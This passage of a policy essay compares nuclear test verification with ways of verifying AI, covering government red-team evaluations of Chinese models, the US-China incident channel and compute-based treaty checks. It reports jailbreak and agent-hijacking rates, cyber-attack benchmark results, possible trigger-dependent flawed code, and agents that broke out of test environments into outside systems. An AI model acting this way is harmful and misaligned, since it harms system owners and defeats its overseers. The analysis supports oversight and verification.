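where a depends on the geology. Suppose b is 0.75 and a is 0.35 higher at Semipalatinsk, figures typical of the scientific debate at the time. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would then overestimate Soviet explosions by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or 2.9. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 440. In 1988 a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, found that the seismic estimates were consistent with Soviet observance of the limit.

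The American government preferred to measure explosions at the test site. Its method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and scientists calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. The Soviets favoured seismic methods. American and Soviet scientists tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, measuring an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

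The experiment tested whether foreign scientists could take accurate measurements at a secret site without learning too much about the bomb. It also gave the Americans a Soviet explosion of known size, which they could use to check their seismic formula. It did not test whether either side had obeyed the 1974 treaty. Both explosions were announced, and a country that had broken the limit every year could have taken part as easily as one that had never broken it. As evidence of compliance, a successful experiment therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

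In June 1990 the two governments signed new rules that let each side use both methods for larger tests, and the treaty finally took effect that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so there were no more Soviet tests to measure. The contacts continued, and in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016) Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, traces the later American and Russian work on securing nuclear material partly to the experiment.

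Like the small first steps in Watson's models of trust, the experiment exposed each side to limited harm if the other behaved badly. But it was useful even to governments that did not intend to trust each other, because better measurement reduces the need for trust.

### American tests of Chinese models

Unlike the inspectors at Yongbyon, testers don't need permission to examine a model whose weights are public. The developer can't refuse, ask for notice or choose the questions, and it may not learn about the test until the results come out. By contrast, the US government could keep closed American models from British testers in September 2026 just by asking the companies to withhold them.

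CAISI published its first large evaluation of this kind in 2025, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. GovConExec's *NIST Review* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek one. DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models, and attackers were 12 times as likely to succeed in hijacking agents built on DeepSeek's models. A hijacked agent might send phishing emails or leak passwords. The summary doesn't give the underlying hijacking rates, so the twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

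CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whereas CAISI placed it closer to the older GPT-5. Checking a company's published claims is a good use of an outside test, because they are among the few things that someone with only the weights can check.

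In the most recent evaluation, CAISI and AISI tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026. One test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and measured how far a model got towards a working attack. The other was a simulated break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

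| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the 41 browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to gain full control | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 45% for its true success rate. One success is still enough to establish that the model can complete the attack, at least against a simulated company with no active defenders. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with either task.

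The testers compared the models' capabilities after switching off the safeguards around the American ones, which ordinary customers cannot do. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it without outside filters and retrain it to refuse less. A criminal may therefore get more help from the Chinese model, even though the American models are more capable of carrying out attacks.

The tester's interests also affect how far its results can be trusted. When the DeepSeek results came out, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, yet the Kimi K3 results appeared in July, so the published record may lean towards findings that suit the government. CAISI's praise of Chinese models is more credible than its criticism, as it is when companies assess their rivals.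 It found that V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics and was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model in five of seven tests. Its claim that China is falling further behind is more doubtful, because an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap.

Open weights let any sceptic download a model and repeat its published benchmarks. CAISI's private tests are harder to check. Iraq had no similar way to let outsiders check for themselves in 2003, so they had to rely on what inspectors and intelligence agencies told them.

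### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for severe risks, protect their data and systems, and be more open about what their models can do. Scott Singer compares these commitments with Western pledges in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Zhipu had already signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

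| Promise | What testers can learn from published weights |
|---|---|
| Test models for severe risks | Which failures remain, but not whether the company looked for them |
| Be open about what models can do | Whether the company's published scores hold up |
| Protect data and systems | Nothing |
| Maintain a safety team | Nothing |
| Zhipu at Seoul: do not release a model whose risks it can't keep below set thresholds | What a released model can do, if the company has published a usable threshold |

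CAISI's jailbreak results are weak evidence that DeepSeek broke a promise, since it could have tested V3.1 thoroughly and released it anyway. Outsiders also cannot use the weights to learn about a company's unreleased models or what its agents did during training.

Tests may not even reveal everything about the released model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI, warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a model might write flawed code only when a request mentions a particular customer, so testers who never mention that customer would miss the flaw. The committee also found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Neither point is evidence that a developer has planted such a flaw.

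Outsiders depend on disclosure to learn what happens inside the companies. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examined Chinese developers' technical papers for security incidents. Colville reports that the papers describe agents exploiting network access that their test environments already allowed, and sometimes crashing internal systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

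Chinese companies may have had no such incidents, or may not have noticed or reported them. Many of these companies withhold details of their safety tests, and Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one Chinese developer has had a comparable incident, and a 10% chance that a developer that had one would mention it in a paper. Finding no mention would lower the observer's estimate only from 50% to about 47%.

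Government rules can also silence a company that wants to speak. Z.ai has removed its public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and says it will publish future findings through state databases. As with AISI and Mythos 5.1, the missing information is better evidence of the government's policy than of what the model can do.

Chinese developers could still regain the ability to refuse tests by keeping the weights of their next models private. According to the House report, Chinese companies have begun to make money from the users their free models attracted, and a company that wants customers to pay has an ordinary reason to stop giving its product away. Outsiders might therefore be wrong to suspect that a model kept private had become dangerous or performed badly.

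### The incident channel and the November dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the US in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to continue it and set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate descriptions the two governments published. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with a channel for "SI incidents" and a further exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version uses "AI" throughout and dates the exchange "in November 2026".

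For now the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. If the term comes to mean only the most advanced systems, an accident with an ordinary model would fall under the Chinese description but not the American one.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both sides had confirmed that the dialogue would take place on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still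 listed it as upcoming.

A postponement would have been weak evidence of bad faith. Either government might delay a meeting to protest about something else, and China had publicly opposed the limits on remote access to advanced chips that the US announced on 16 November. Holding the meeting on time would be weak evidence of good faith, since a government gives up little by attending. An agreed text would be more informative.

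After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If the two sides later disagree about whether a person who approves a machine's list of targets is "involved", they will have no wording to consult. The people who argued in 2024 about what AI companies had promised Britain had much the same problem.

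The channel has similar gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who will staff it, which incidents count or what either side should do after an alert. Interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that quietly entered a government portal, as OpenAI's did in Australia, would require an alert under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

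### What an unanswered message would mean

Suppose American officials trace an attack on a US company to an AI agent that seems to be running in China. They send a message through the channel and hear nothing for a day. The worst explanation is that the Chinese government ordered the attack. But the government might instead be hiding an accident, or might not know what a Chinese company's agent has done. The Americans might also have traced the attack to the wrong country.

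The table gives illustrative probabilities for these explanations. In the first case, the channel has no rules, so silence is common whatever the cause. In the second, both governments have agreed to staff the channel at all hours and to confirm receipt within an hour, even if they have nothing else to say. A government that knows nothing would almost always reply, so any silence is more likely to be deliberate.

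| Explanation | Before the message | Chance of silence, no rules | Belief after silence | Chance of silence, duty to confirm | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government ordered the attack | 10% | 70% | 11% | 30% | 29% |
| It is hiding an accident | 20% | 60% | 18% | 20% | 38% |
| It doesn't know about the accident | 40% | 80% | 48% | 5% | 19% |
| The attack came from elsewhere | 30% | 50% | 23% | 5% | 14% |

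A day's silence hardly changes the probability of a deliberate attack if there are no rules, but nearly triples it if there is a duty to confirm receipt. Even then, the innocent explanations and the hidden accident are together more likely than a deliberate attack. Officials who planned to retaliate on the basis of silence would make the same mistake as those who took Iraq's obstruction as proof of stockpiles. They would need independent evidence, such as records of the attack from the server's owner.

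China has left American messages unanswered for political reasons before. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the US had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China was expressing anger, and the Americans learned nothing new from the refusal about what the balloon had been doing.

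Silence on an alert channel is also hard to interpret, because each government can report only the incidents it knows about. Triolo argues that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. China already has such a rule for cybersecurity incidents, while Colville notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for companies to disclose theirs publicly. If Chinese companies comply, their government may know more about its developers' accidents than the American government knows about its own, which would make China's silence about a real accident more suspicious.

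Regular test messages would be an easy way to help rule out a technical fault as the reason for silence. If the two sides exchanged a routine message every day and one failed to arrive, technicians could look for a fault before a crisis. The Washington–Moscow hotline has worked this way since the 1960s.

### Pilots for AI agreements

No agreement between the US and China yet limits how either develops AI, so there is no compliance to verify, but there are verification methods to try out. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker recommends building an initial verification system whose gaps governments could close quickly if they later wanted a treaty. He also calls for research on ways to inspect computing hardware without exposing secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent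 approaches. Some rely on security features in AI chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

A common objection is that AI leaves fewer physical traces than nuclear material. Plutonium is radioactive, takes large plants to make and carries evidence of its age. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives and do not decay, and their owner can edit the records of how the model was trained. A state could also run a forbidden experiment on the same chips that ran a harmless chatbot an hour earlier.

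Baker replies that verification can focus on the hardware. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them are large and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count chips much as they once counted missiles. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what the chips have been doing. The chips would occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, and the owner would later have to show inspectors a training history that fits those records. Inspectors could rerun parts of that history to see whether it produces the same results. An invented history would be hard to reconcile with the records, just as North Korea's claim of a single experiment was hard to reconcile with plutonium of three different ages.

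This answers the objection only for large training runs. Running a finished model, or retraining it for a new purpose, takes far fewer chips. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a limit that covers every dangerous model today may miss some in a few years. Inspectors can't apply Shavit's method to chips they don't know about, so he also wants a record of who buys chips.

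A pilot modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment could start with a harmless task. Each country would run an agreed training job in one of its own data centres, and visitors from the other would estimate its size using their own instruments. If 1,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for ten days, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^23 operations. The host would know this figure in advance and disclose it only after the visitors had submitted their estimate. An estimate within 10% would suggest that the instruments work. If the visitors were out by a factor of three, as an analyst in the 1980s could have been about Soviet explosions, the two sides would discover the error before a treaty depended on such measurements.

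The host country could check whether the instruments had picked up anything secret, such as the model's design. The risk of exposing secrets may be the bigger obstacle, since both governments treat their leading models as a strategic advantage. Refusing to take part would therefore be weak evidence that a country planned to cheat. If it refused after helping to design the instruments and seeing them work, secrecy alone would be a less convincing explanation.
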